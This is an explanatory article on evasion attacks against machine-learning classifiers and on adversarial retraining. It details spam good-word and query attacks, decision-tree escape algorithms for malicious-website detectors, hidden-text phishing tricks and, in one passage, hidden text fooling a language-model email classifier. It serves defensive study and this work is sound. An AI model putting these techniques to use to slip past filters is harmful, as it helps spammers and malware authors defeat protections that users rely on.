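# Evasion of machine-learning classifiers by feature manipulation, and what proactive retraining does against it

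## What evasion is and how its damage and effort are measured

A machine-learning classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes using rules learned from labelled examples. Mail providers use classifiers to filter spam, antivirus companies use them to detect malicious software (malware), and browsers use them to warn about fraudulent websites. In each case, someone who loses money when the classifier works can alter the message, file or page until it gets through. An evasion attack is a change like this, made to an input at the time of use so that a trained classifier mislabels it. Evasion does not change the training data, unlike poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts that data so that the classifier learns bad rules.

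NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first evasions of spam filters to 2004, when Dalvi et al. and Lowd and Meek showed that altered messages could fool the filters' linear classifiers. Defenders have often responded by retraining classifiers on altered malicious inputs with their correct labels. It is hard to tell from the literature whether this helps, and by how much, partly because researchers use the same names for different measurements.

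### A message and its score

A classifier does not work on an email directly. Software called a feature extractor first turns the email into a list of numbers, the feature vector, in which each number describes one property. Take an invented message, "You have won a prize! Claim it here or here", with two links, from an address the recipient has never written to. A very small spam filter might handle it like this:

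| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the word "prize" (1 or 0) | 1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Number of links | 2 | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| Unknown sender (1 or 0) | 1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Number of office words ("agenda", "invoice") | 0 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Constant | | | −2.5 |
| **Score** | | | **+2.1** |

The feature vector is (1, 2, 1, 0). The filter multiplies each value by its weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a linear score, $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$. If the score is at or above a threshold, here zero, the message goes to the spam folder. Training searches for weights and a constant that produce few errors on labelled examples, and these numbers are fixed in the trained classifier.

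Now the spammer adds a line at the bottom reading "agenda, minutes, invoice". One feature goes from 0 to 3, the score drops by 2.7 to −0.6, and the message reaches the inbox with its offer and both links intact. The message would still have been classified as spam if the spammer had only added two office words (a score of 0.3), misspelled "prize" as "pr1ze" (0.1), or deleted both links (0.5). Deleting the links would also have ruined the message, since the recipient would have nothing to click.

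A message that scores −0.6 only narrowly evades the filter. If the defender lowered the threshold to −1, the filter would catch the message again, along with some genuine mail. For this reason, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) assumes an attacker who lowers the score as far as possible within a limit on the total change, rather than stopping at the first version that passes. Real classifiers have many more features, and most do not simply add up weights, but they usually still compare a score with a threshold.

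### What the attacker knows and may change

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the classifier, including its weights, which the spammer in the example might have known. A black-box attacker sees only the classifier's outputs and learns by sending queries, each of which submits one input. The search takes longer when the output is only a label than when it includes the score, because the score lets the attacker see whether an edit helped even if the message is still classified as spam. Many cases fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the features but not the weights.

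Biggio and colleagues describe how an attacker who cannot inspect the target filter can collect similar data, train a surrogate classifier on it, and attack the surrogate, hoping that the result also fools the target. If the target answers queries, the attacker can use the answers to label the surrogate's training data, which makes the surrogate a closer copy of the target.

Attackers sometimes have white-box access in practice, although NIST justifies assuming it mainly as a test of the worst case. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an attack on the model Gmail uses to identify an attachment's file type, which determines which malware scanner examines it. Google had released that model as open-source software with the same parameters it was using in production.

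The attacker's permitted changes form the capability set. Some limits are simple (a word count cannot be negative), and others depend on the domain. Biggio and colleagues note that removing content from PDF malware is not feasible, and that adding content may change several features at once. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes each program by features that are either present (1) or absent (0), and lets the attacker add features but never remove them, so that the program keeps working. With three features, malware at (1, 0, 0) has four permitted versions: itself, (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Malware with $k$ of $m$ features present has $2^{m-k}$ permitted versions, far too many to list for any real detector.

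A feature-space attack edits the feature vector, but a real attacker has to deliver a file. A realizable attack changes the actual file, page or message and preserves its malicious function. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) explains that a simulated attacker may add an object to a PDF and reduce the file size in the same step, which may be impossible with a real file. The size of a change also doesn't reliably show whether the attack will still work. Inserting many instructions that do nothing is a large change that leaves the malware working, while removing one JavaScript tag is a tiny change that may break it. Tong and colleagues call a feature "conserved" if the attacker cannot change it on its own without breaking the malicious function.

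*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tested one Windows malware detector against a feature-space attack and a realizable attack that rewrites parts of a program's control flow. The feature-space attack succeeded on 100% of the malware and the realizable attack on 13%. Only the feature-space attacker had white-box access, so the gap cannot be attributed to realism alone. Retraining against either attack gave no useful protection against the other.

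### How many malicious inputs pass

Three rates describe the damage:

- The false-negative rate is the share of malicious inputs that the classifier labels benign.
- The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it labels malicious.
- The attack success rate is the share of malicious inputs, detected before the attack, that pass after it.

Because the attack success rate leaves out whatever the classifier was missing anyway, it understates how much gets through. The conversion is

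$$\text{misses under attack} = \text{baseline misses} + (1 - \text{baseline misses}) \times \text{attack success rate}.$$

Suppose a detector receives 1,000 malicious files and misses 100 of them, a baseline miss rate of 10%. An attack with an 80% success rate gets 720 of the other 900 through, so 820 files pass in total, and the miss rate rises to 82%. This calculation assumes that every attacker uses the attack and that files which already passed continue to pass. If only half of the attackers used it, the miss rate would be 10% + 90% × 50% × 80%, or 46%.

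The conversion matters most when two classifiers have different baselines. Li and colleagues retrained their detector in two ways against the realizable attack. One version cut the attack's success rate to 5.1% and kept ordinary detection close to its previous level. The other cut it to 3.2%, but its detection of unaltered malware dropped by 32–44%. If the two versions missed, say, 10% and 45% of unaltered malware, about 15% of malware would get past the first under attack and about 47% would get past the second, despite the second's lower attack success rate.

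Papers also use different denominators for the success rate. *PhantomCall* (2026), an attack on malware detectors, divides successes by the number of malware files that the detector had caught, as above. *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (2026) divides by all altered malware, which would raise the rate from 80% to 82% in the example of the 1,000 files, and by much more for a weak detector. In *Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors Using Control Flow Graphs* (2026), one attack has a success rate of about 70% over all attempts, and about 97% when samples that the attack could not improve are excluded. The numerator also varies. *ALIBI* (2026) tests language models that grade files on a four-step scale from benign to malicious, and reports both a strict rate, for files that fall all the way from malicious to benign, and a soft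 rate, for any downgrade.

A false-negative rate means little without the false-positive rate, since a filter that marks every message as spam has a false-negative rate of zero. Any defender can catch more attacks by lowering the detection threshold, but this also blocks more legitimate mail. Because benign inputs usually far outnumber malicious ones, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. For example, if 1,000 of a million files are malicious, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate and a 10% false-negative rate produces 9,990 false alarms and 900 correct detections. A fair comparison of an ordinary and a retrained classifier therefore sets their thresholds to give the same false-positive rate. Li and colleagues do this at three different false-positive rates.

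### What an evasion costs

An attack that works on every file but takes a month per file is a smaller problem than one that works on half the files and takes a second per file. Researchers measure the attacker's effort in several ways, and each measure suits some attackers better than others.

The oldest measure is the number of changes an attacker makes. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) looks for the smallest number of features that an attacker has to add or remove. For spam, the usual measure is the number of modified words. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) argues that a heavily edited message is less effective at selling. For malicious PDFs, the same paper suggests measuring growth in file size, because larger files take longer to transmit and so infect fewer machines.

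Attackers do not always have a reason to keep their changes small. Nasr and colleagues report that changing 13 bytes of a file fooled Gmail's file-type model in 90% of cases, and that after their defence an attacker with ample resources needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. They concede that the byte count is an imperfect measure. Nobody checks whether malware still resembles the original, and a version with 1,000 changed bytes does just as much harm. The count is better evidence of the model's fragility than of the attacker's effort.

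For black-box attackers the natural unit is the query. Lowd and Meek introduced this kind of measure in 2005, as *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) recounts: the difficulty of evasion is the number of queries an attacker needs to find an input that passes at close to the lowest possible cost. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, object that queries do not all cost the same. A query that the system flags as malicious may get the attacker's account suspended, and a query that passes costs almost nothing. They propose

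$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $c_0$ is the small price of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ the much larger extra price of a flagged one. On an image classifier, an attack called RayS needed a median of 328 queries, of which 244 were flagged. The authors also redesigned existing attacks to be stealthier. One redesign cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 and multiplied the harmless ones by 350 to 1,400, a bargain only where a flag is very expensive. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) extends the idea to any ratio between the two prices.

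Effort can also be measured in time. *PhantomCall* reports how quickly its attack produces working evasions, because an attack that takes minutes of computation poses a different risk from one that takes hours. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) weight each change to a phishing site by how long it takes to have effect. A change the operator can make within a day, such as installing a free security certificate, counts as one unit, and one that takes weeks, such as building up web traffic, counts as four. A site's minimal evasion cost is the lowest total weight of any set of changes that gets it past the detector. The median was 2 for each of four classifiers, whose accuracies ranged from 92.7% to 96.5%. Allagan and colleagues chose the weights themselves and argue that only the order of the weights matters.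 They also used a cut-off of 0.5 for all four classifiers, which does not guarantee equal false-positive rates.

Three words, 13 bytes, 328 queries and two units of phishing work cannot be converted to a common measure of effort. Even a shared unit can mislead, because changing ten of the 30 features that Allagan and colleagues use is different from changing ten of the 6,087 in one of the PDF detectors that Tong and colleagues test. Success also depends on how much effort the attacker is allowed, so a success rate holds only for the effort limit and set of capabilities under which it was measured. Comparisons within one study are usually sound, but a higher success rate in another study may only mean that its simulation allowed the attacker more effort or capabilities.

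### Training on simulated attacks

Adversarial training puts a simulated attacker inside the training procedure. The aim is to choose the classifier with the smallest expected loss when every malicious input arrives in the worst form that the attacker is permitted to give it. Loss here is a penalty for error, and it grows as the score moves further in the wrong direction. As a formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\, \mathbf{1}[y=1]\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', 1) \;+\; \mathbf{1}[y=0]\, L(\theta, x, 0) \Big]$$

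Here $\theta$ is the classifier's parameters (the weights and the constant in the spam filter), $y$ is 1 for malicious inputs and 0 for benign ones, $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $S(x)$ is the set of permitted versions of input $x$. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the general form, in which the attacker may alter every input. Al-Dujaili and colleagues restrict the maximum to malware, because someone who writes a benign program has no reason to make it look malicious.

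In the spam example, let $S(x)$ allow up to three added office words. The worst version of the prize message is then the one that scored −0.6. Training on it with the label "spam" might shrink the weight on office words from −0.9 to −0.5, which would raise the message's score to 0.6 and send it to the spam folder. A spammer who adds five office words would still get through, with a score of −0.4, because the simulation added at most three. A genuine order confirmation from a new supplier, with four links and three office words, would move from −1.0 to 0.2 and become a false positive.

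Mądry and colleagues point out that, in principle, if the loss is small even at the inner maximum, no permitted change can fool the classifier. In practice, nobody can search all $2^{m-k}$ versions of a program, so training relies on an attack algorithm that finds versions with high loss but may miss the worst one. Some retraining procedures come with a proof that bounds the remaining risk, but most hardened classifiers, meaning those that have been through adversarial training, are supported only by test results. According to NIST, adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs and requires more computing. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the more computationally demanding defence against the realizable attack multiplied training time by 76.8.

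Defenders can retrain before or after the attacks arrive. In reactive retraining they collect evasions from real use, label them and train again, sometimes with new features. This also helps with drift, the gradual change in inputs that makes a classifier less accurate even when nobody is trying to evade it. Proactive training is adversarial training done before the attacks appear in use. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, first published in 2014, recommend simulating attacks before deployment. They argue that attackers then need more time and skill for each new evasion, which slows the arms race, but they do not claim that this ends it.

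The argument depends on the designer guessing well. NIST describes a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial phishing detector. Of the 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, 100 were evasion attempts. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the kind of optimisation that researchers simulate.

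## Email spam filters: adding innocent words, and frequent retraining

The spammer who added "agenda, minutes, invoice" to the prize message needed to know which words would help. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many such words it takes to get a message past a realistic filter, and examined how a spammer could find them without seeing the filter's weights. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail volunteers had labeled as spam or legitimate, and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first week of May 2004. The features were the words in the subject and body, plus some properties of the headers. Dropping features that occurred fewer than ten times left just under 290,000.

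Lowd and Meek set both thresholds to give a false-positive rate of 10%, which no mail provider would accept. They attributed part of that rate to users who had labelled messages wrongly. They also briefly tried 5%, and the filters became easier to evade, as one would expect, because with a higher threshold a spam message's score doesn't have to drop as far to get through.

### Two filters made of word weights

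The naive Bayes filter, then the most popular kind, estimates how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. It treats the words as independent of one another (the "naive" part), so the evidence from each word simply adds up:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid X)}{P(\text{legit}\mid X)} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(X_i\mid \text{spam})}{P(X_i\mid \text{legit})}$$

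A word that occurs in 1% of legitimate messages and 0.1% of spam has a weight of log(0.1), or about −2.3. A word that is more common in spam has a positive weight.

Like naive Bayes, the maximum-entropy filter, better known today as logistic regression, adds up word weights and compares the total with a threshold. Naive Bayes estimates each word's weight on its own, while maximum-entropy training adjusts all the weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail. At the same false-positive rate, the maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

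To compare the two, Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding a word with a weight of −0.01 then lowers that message's score by 1% of the amount needed to get it through. Added words whose weights total −1 get half of the blocked spam through, which is an attack success rate of 50%.

The average weight of the words on a spammer's list therefore determines how many the spammer needs. An average of −0.05 requires 1/0.05 = 20 words, and an average of −0.01 requires 100.

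### Guessing the words

A spammer who gets no feedback from the filter has to guess which words to add. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam on average, because so many spammers were already padding their messages with them. Words that are common in ordinary English did help, but the spammer needed between 845 and 2,110 of them, depending on where the word counts came from.

Lowd and Meek made their best guesses by comparing two public collections. They divided word frequencies in news articles, written English, spoken English or internet discussion groups by the frequencies in an archive of recent spam. Words that were common in the first collection and rare in the second came first on the list. This approximates how naive Bayes calculates its weights, and it worked well. Adding 112 words was enough against naive Bayes, and 149 against maximum entropy.

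Those two figures slightly overstate how easy the attack is, because a spammer with no feedback would not know which source of words to use. The 112 words came from the news articles and the 149 from the discussion groups. Each source was the worst choice against the other filter, where the attack needed 735 words from the news articles or 257 from the discussion groups.

### Finding the words with test messages

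A spammer with an account behind the filter can do better by sending test messages and checking which ones arrive. The spammer learns nothing from most test messages, because one extra word rarely changes the outcome. Both of Lowd and Meek's query attacks therefore begin by finding a message very close to the filter's threshold. The attacker takes a legitimate message, removes words that the spam message lacks, then adds words from the spam message, one at a time, until the filter blocks the result. The last two versions differ by a single word and fall just on either side of the threshold.

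In the First-N attack, the spammer adds each dictionary word in turn to the version of the message that the filter barely classifies as spam. If the message then passes, the word has a negative weight, and the spammer adds it to the list. The search stops when the list has N words.

Best-N looks for the strongest innocent words by testing them against bad words. Suppose the message is 0.01 above the threshold and the spammer adds "prize", which has a weight of +0.10. Adding "minutes" (−0.04) leaves the message blocked, but adding "meeting" (−0.30) gets it through, so "meeting" must outweigh "prize". The spammer repeats this with other bad words to narrow the list to the N best.

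| Attack | Naive Bayes: words (queries) | Maximum entropy: words (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess without feedback | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First-N | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best-N | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Against the maximum-entropy filter, Best-N needs 11 fewer words per message than First-N but about 65,000 more queries. Whether the extra queries are worthwhile depends on the spammer's business. Lowd and Meek think 100,000 queries are reasonable for getting 10 million messages delivered, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. The spammer only has to build the list once and can reuse it in every message until the filter changes.

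### Why the more accurate filter was easier to evade

The maximum-entropy filter caught more spam than naive Bayes and was slightly harder to evade by guessing, but a spammer who could query it needed only about a third as many words to evade it. The most negative weights explain this difference, since the average negative weight was nearly the same in both filters (about −0.023 in one and −0.024 in the other). The most negative weight in naive Bayes was −0.13, so a spammer needs at least eight words to reach a total of −1. In the maximum-entropy filter it was −0.63, so a single feature could contribute almost two-thirds of that total. Such features are hard to guess, but a systematic search will find the ones that are words.

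Lowd and Meek tried to remove extreme weights with stronger regularisation, a penalty during training that keeps weights small. They cut the assumed variance of the weights from 0.1 to 0.01. Every attack then needed 60% to 100% more words and up to three times as many queries. For Best-N that would mean roughly 14 to 18 words instead of 9, still well below the 29 needed against naive Bayes. They expected an even stronger penalty to help further but reduce accuracy on ordinary mail.

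They thought two other defences were unpromising. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer can search the web for real paragraphs that contain the right words. The filter could also give wrong answers at random to confuse a spammer who is testing which words help, but the spammer can repeat each test and average the results.

### One round of retraining

Retraining was the defence that did work. Lowd and Meek split their test messages into two halves of 5,000. To each spam message in the first half, they added random words from a list of 1,000 good words until it passed. If 100 words were not enough, they left the message unchanged. They added this half to the original training data with the correct labels, duplicated it so that the 500,000 older messages would not outweigh it, and retrained. Then they attacked using the spam in the second half.

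| Change in the amount of spam blocked under attack | First-N words | Best-N words |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, original | −62.5% | −87.2% |
| Naive Bayes, retrained | +0.02% | +1.4% |
| Maximum entropy, original | −99.8% | −99.9% |
| Maximum entropy, retrained | +0.3% | −0.15% |

Retraining almost completely reversed the attack's effect. The retrained naive Bayes filter blocked exactly as much spam with the added words as without them, and all the retrained filters blocked slightly more unaltered spam than they had before retraining.

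The test establishes less than the table suggests, because Lowd and Meek do not describe the spammer returning to the retrained filter to build a new list. The lists held 1,000 words out of a dictionary of 23,000, and retraining can make those 1,000 less useful to the spammer while thousands of other good words keep their negative weights. A new First-N search might take only a few thousand queries. It might also find weaker words than the first search did, but the experiment does not show whether it would. Lowd and Meek also favoured the defence slightly by choosing the number of duplicates that performed best on the test data.

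They call the results preliminary and "assume (and hope!)" that the defender can retrain faster than spammers can find new word lists. Although the experiment simulated the attacks, this kind of retraining is reactive because its purpose is to catch up with words that spammers already overuse. A later procedure, tested on email from the company Enron, attacks the classifier again after each retraining, which this experiment did not do.

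### Anticipating the spammer

A year earlier, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, had tried to get ahead of the attacker. They treat spam filtering as a game in which both sides have costs. The spammer pays something for each change to a message and earns something for each spam delivered. The defender loses a little when spam gets through and much more when the filter blocks a legitimate message. (The model also charges the defender for measuring each feature, which matters in counter-terrorism but costs next to nothing with email.)

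The spammer's best move is the cheapest set of changes that gets the message past an ordinary naive Bayes filter, provided that it costs less than the delivery is worth. Since the defender can calculate this move too, the defender can correct the filter for it. Let $A(x)$ be the form in which the spammer sends an original message $x$. The probability of receiving a message $x'$, if it is spam, is then

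$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x\mid\text{spam}).$$

For each message, the corrected filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into it. A message therefore becomes suspicious if a few strongly innocent words make it just innocent enough to pass.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on a linguistics mailing list with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. In the simplest version, the spammer lost 1 point for each added word and gained 20 for each delivered message, so it was worth adding up to 20 words. Naive Bayes missed 94 of the 481 spam messages without an attack and all 481 with it. The corrected filter missed 93 under attack, and its false positives fell from two to none. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead of adding new ones, the corrected filter missed 164 spam messages, compared with 408 for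 naive Bayes.

These striking numbers come from a filter correcting for a spammer whose every move it could compute. Lowd and Meek object that the model assumes the spammer knows the filter completely and follows an optimal strategy, but doesn't know the filter has been adjusted. They leave open whether the approach would work against "imperfect yet tenacious" opponents.

The objection has force because the corrected filter assumes that spammers add only the words they need to get through. If a spammer adds enough extra words that removing any one of them makes no difference, no original message would lead to that result under the model. The filter then scores the message much as ordinary naive Bayes would, so it could get through even where a message with only the necessary words would be caught.

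Dalvi and colleagues also simulated the game over several rounds. Their corrected filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but its performance swung back and forth between two levels. When the spammer overused certain words in one round, the filter stopped treating them as innocent in the next, so the spammer dropped them. Once the words had disappeared from spam, retraining made them count as innocent again, and the spammer went back to using them. The simulated spammer was simplified, but the result suggests that a filter trained only on the latest attacks can lose what it learned from earlier ones.

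### The cheapest evasion

If complete knowledge is unrealistic, how much can an attacker learn by asking? Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, turned this into a mathematical problem. The attacker starts from an ideal message $x^a$, the one that would sell best, and each departure from it has a price:

$$a(x)=\sum_i a_i\,|x_i-x_i^a|.$$

The attacker tries to find a message that the classifier labels legitimate and that differs as little as possible, or nearly so, from the spam they want to send. The number of queries must grow only polynomially with the number of features. The attacker does not need to reconstruct the whole classifier.

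If a linear classifier's features can take any value, an attacker can easily evade it at a cost as close to the minimum as desired. If changing one feature lowers the score by 3 per unit of cost and changing another lowers it by 2, the attacker should change only the first, as far as necessary. The attacker can find the best feature by varying each one in a series of queries.

Words that are simply present or absent are harder, because the attacker can change each of them only once and has to find a good combination. Lowd and Meek prove that even determining whether a given word can ever affect the label is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. A good evasion is still within reach. If every change costs the same, the attacker can start from any legitimate message, list its differences from the ideal spam, and repeat two steps:

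1. Undo any change that the message can do without.
2. Replace any two changes with one new change, if the message still passes.

When neither step is possible, the message has at most twice as many changes as the minimum needed to pass the filter. If a solution with less than half as many changes existed, its most useful change would be worth more than the two least useful changes in the current message, so the attacker could still replace those two with it.

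In tests on the same Hotmail filters, the results were much better than this guarantee. With the full dictionary, the median evasion took 23 word changes against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy, about 14% and 17% above the minimum. No run ended more than 50% above the minimum. The search took a median of 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. Limiting it to 1,000 common words cut these medians to 25,000 and 10,000 queries, but raised the median number of word changes to 34 and 12. These figures exclude the runs in which the search could not start because swapping words in the body was not enough to change the label (16% for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy).

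*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extends the theory to any classifier for which one of the two classes forms a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. For linear filters, its method needs fewer queries than earlier work, and it does not have to reconstruct the boundary between spam and legitimate mail. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* shows that this method stays efficient at every level of precision when the attacker's cost is a sum of individual changes, as it is here.

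All of this assumes that the classifier does not change while the attacker works. Lowd and Meek end by asking whether what an attacker learns about a filter would still be of any use if the defender retrained it often.

### Hidden words and split words in current email

In the early models, every added word makes the spammer's message longer or less persuasive. Hiding the words with formatting avoids most of that drawback. *Too salty to handle*, a report by Cisco's Talos security researchers on email they monitored from March 2024 to July 2025, describes spammers who add irrelevant text that the recipient cannot see. One fake PayPal message contained an invisible sentence about an order, and another phishing email hid French words that misled the filter's language detection. The researchers also showed that a little hidden text could make a small language model classify a phishing email as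 an invitation to schedule a meeting instead of a request for action.

Spammers use the technique widely. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than a million retail-themed phishing emails padded with hidden stories, chat and project notes. *ИИ-фильтр почты обвели вокруг пальца тем же трюком, что и в нулевых* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on those findings, cites Barracuda as saying that conventional mail gateways have long been able to expose hidden text, whereas most AI-based filters treat visible and hidden words alike. Barracuda sells email security, so its account of competing products needs some caution. Cisco Talos recommends stripping out invisible text before classification. This removes the added words whatever they are, so the defender does not have to learn each new list. Hidden formatting alone is weaker evidence of spam,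 since legitimate senders use it to fit one message to several screen sizes.

Spam filters and spammers have also become faster. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* describes a language model, introduced in Gmail during 2024, that raised the amount of spam blocked by 20% and checks a thousand times as many user reports of spam each day. Udinmwen (2026), in *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams*, reports on a criminal toolkit that tests messages against spam filters and automatically rewrites the ones they block. A language model can propose a whole new message after each failure, whereas First-N needed thousands of test messages to find useful words one by one.

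Spammers also disguise incriminating words instead of outweighing them with innocent ones. In tests on text-message spam, *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that misspellings, look-alike letters and similar changes pushed three conventional classifiers below 20% accuracy, while one based on the language model BERT performed much better against the visible changes. In Gmail, Google (2023) replaced the component that turns text into numbers with one designed to tolerate such manipulation. Spam detection rose by 38% and false positives fell by 19.4%. A change of threshold alone cannot explain the gain, because both kinds of error fell.

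Microsoft (2026) gives the most detailed recent account from a large provider. On 9 February 2026 its researchers saw a sudden rise in business-loan phishing emails with invisible characters inside words such as "funding". The recipient saw a normal word, but software that did not remove the characters would have read two fragments. At its peak the campaign sent 2.37 million messages in a day, through a legitimate marketing service whose good reputation made the mail harder to block.

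Microsoft says it flagged over 99% of the messages using protections that did not depend on detecting the invisible characters. These included sender and link reputation, authentication checks, machine-learning classifiers and, where needed, software that reads the text from an image of the message as the recipient would see it. The figure covers the whole system, so it does not show how well a classifier working from the text alone would have done. The characters also made the messages easier to detect, because they almost never occur in ordinary email. Microsoft's first detection rule produced false alarms mainly on the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same characters, so its researchers excluded those emojis. After 15 May the senders largely stopped using the characters, but the phishing campaign continued.

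## Malicious websites: proactive training of decision trees

Defenders train malicious-website detectors largely on public blacklists and public web pages, so an attacker can use the same data to train a nearly identical surrogate classifier. A spammer usually can't do this because a spam filter's training mail is private, and has to guess or test which words the filter treats as signs of legitimate mail. In *An Evasion and Counter-Evasion Study in Malicious Websites Detection*, Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2014) considered the extreme case, where the attacker has the defender's own classifier, and had the defender respond with proactive training.

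The sites in the study install malware on visitors' computers, often as soon as the page opens. A defender can recognise such a site by visiting it with a honeypot, a computer set up to be attacked while software records what happens. This method is accurate but slow, taking 19.5 seconds per site according to *Detecting and Characterizing Malicious Websites* (Xu, 2014), a dissertation that covers the same experiments in more detail. A classifier that inspects the page without running it is faster, but the attacker controls most of what the classifier inspects.

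### The data and the tree

Over 40 days, Xu and colleagues downloaded addresses from public blacklists and visited each site with a honeypot. The lists held an average of 6,763 sites a day, of which only 838 were still online and malicious. In total, they found 17,091 distinct malicious sites. For every malicious site, they used four benign ones from a ranking of the 10,000 most visited websites.

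A crawler extracted 124 features from each site. Of these, 105 are properties of the address and the page, such as the length of the URL and the number of scripts. The other 19 are properties of the network traffic during the fetch, such as its duration and the number of packets.

The classifier was a decision tree built with an algorithm called J48. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, rather than adding up weights as the spam filters did. Each test compares one feature with a threshold, and the answer leads either to another test or to a leaf, which labels the site "benign" or "malicious". On unaltered sites the tree had a false-negative rate of 0.79% and a false-positive rate of 0.14%. Those rates may understate its errors in general use, because the benign sites were among the most popular on the web. A small, badly maintained but harmless site could well look more suspicious.

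Xu also found that classifiers trained on one day's sites were much less accurate on another day's, a case of drift. The evasion experiments therefore used fresh data for each day and averaged the results. On a typical day, the defender trained on 571 malicious and 2,237 benign sites, and the attacker tried to disguise another 282 malicious ones.

### Two routes to a benign leaf

Xu and colleagues devised two attack algorithms, F1 and F2, and explain both with a small invented tree. Only two routes in it end at a benign leaf:

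- $7 < X_9 \le 13$, $X_4 \le 0$, $X_{16} \le 9.1$ and $X_{18} > 2.3$
- $X_9 > 13$, $X_{10} \le 3.9$ and $X_1 \le 1.7$

F1 starts from the malicious leaf that the site has reached and reverses the last test before it, which sends the site to the leaf's sibling, the other branch of that test. Take a site with $X_4=-1$, $X_9=5$, $X_{16}=5$ and $X_{18}=5$. It passes the tests $X_9 \le 13$ and $X_4 \le 0$, then fails because $X_9 \le 7$. To reverse that last test, F1 has to raise $X_9$ above 7. It must also keep $X_9$ at 13 or below, or the site would leave this part of the tree at the very first test. The permitted values form the escape interval:

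$$\big([\min_9,\max_9]\setminus[\min_9,7]\big)\cap[\min_9,13]=(7,13]$$

F1 picks a random value from the interval, such as 8. With this one change, the site passes the remaining tests on $X_{16}$ and $X_{18}$ and reaches a benign leaf. If $X_{18}$ had been 2, the site would have reached another malicious leaf, and F1 would have repeated the step by raising $X_{18}$ above 2.3.

F2 works from the benign leaves instead. It compares the site with every benign route, counts the features that don't fit, and tries the route with the fewest mismatches. For example, a site with $X_1=2.3$, $X_4=0.3$, $X_9=5.3$, $X_{10}=3$, $X_{16}=7.9$ and $X_{18}=2.1$ has three features that don't fit the first route ($X_4$, $X_9$ and $X_{18}$) but only two that don't fit the second ($X_9$ and $X_1$). F2 therefore changes $X_9$ to, say, 17 and $X_1$ to 1.4. If the rules on permitted changes forbid this, F2 tries the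 other route, and if that fails too, it leaves the site unchanged.

Neither search takes long. On an ordinary laptop, F1 needed 1.67 milliseconds per site and F2 needed 8.18, according to Xu.

### Which changes the attacker may make

Several kinds of constraint limit the capability set. Domain constraints keep each feature within its possible values, so a URL cannot be shorter than its protocol and host name. Semantic constraints preserve the attack itself. If the site needs a script to infect visitors, the number of scripts cannot fall to zero. The attacker also cannot change the country where the site's owner registered it, because that record is held elsewhere.

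The conference paper leaves out a third kind for lack of space, and the dissertation supplies it. Some features rise and fall together. A longer page takes longer to fetch, and more redirects cause more address lookups. A defender could spot a site on which only one of a correlated pair had changed, so the attacker has to adjust the other as well. Xu predicts the correlated feature from those already changed,

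$$\hat{x}_{j+1}=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_jx_j,$$

and allows only values within a margin of error around the prediction. In the F2 example, suppose that $X_{10}$ is correlated with $X_9$ and $X_1$. Once they change, $X_{10}$ has to move too, perhaps from 3 to 3.5. That is still below the limit of 3.9, so the evasion works. If the margin had only allowed values above 3.9, F2 would have had to give up this route.

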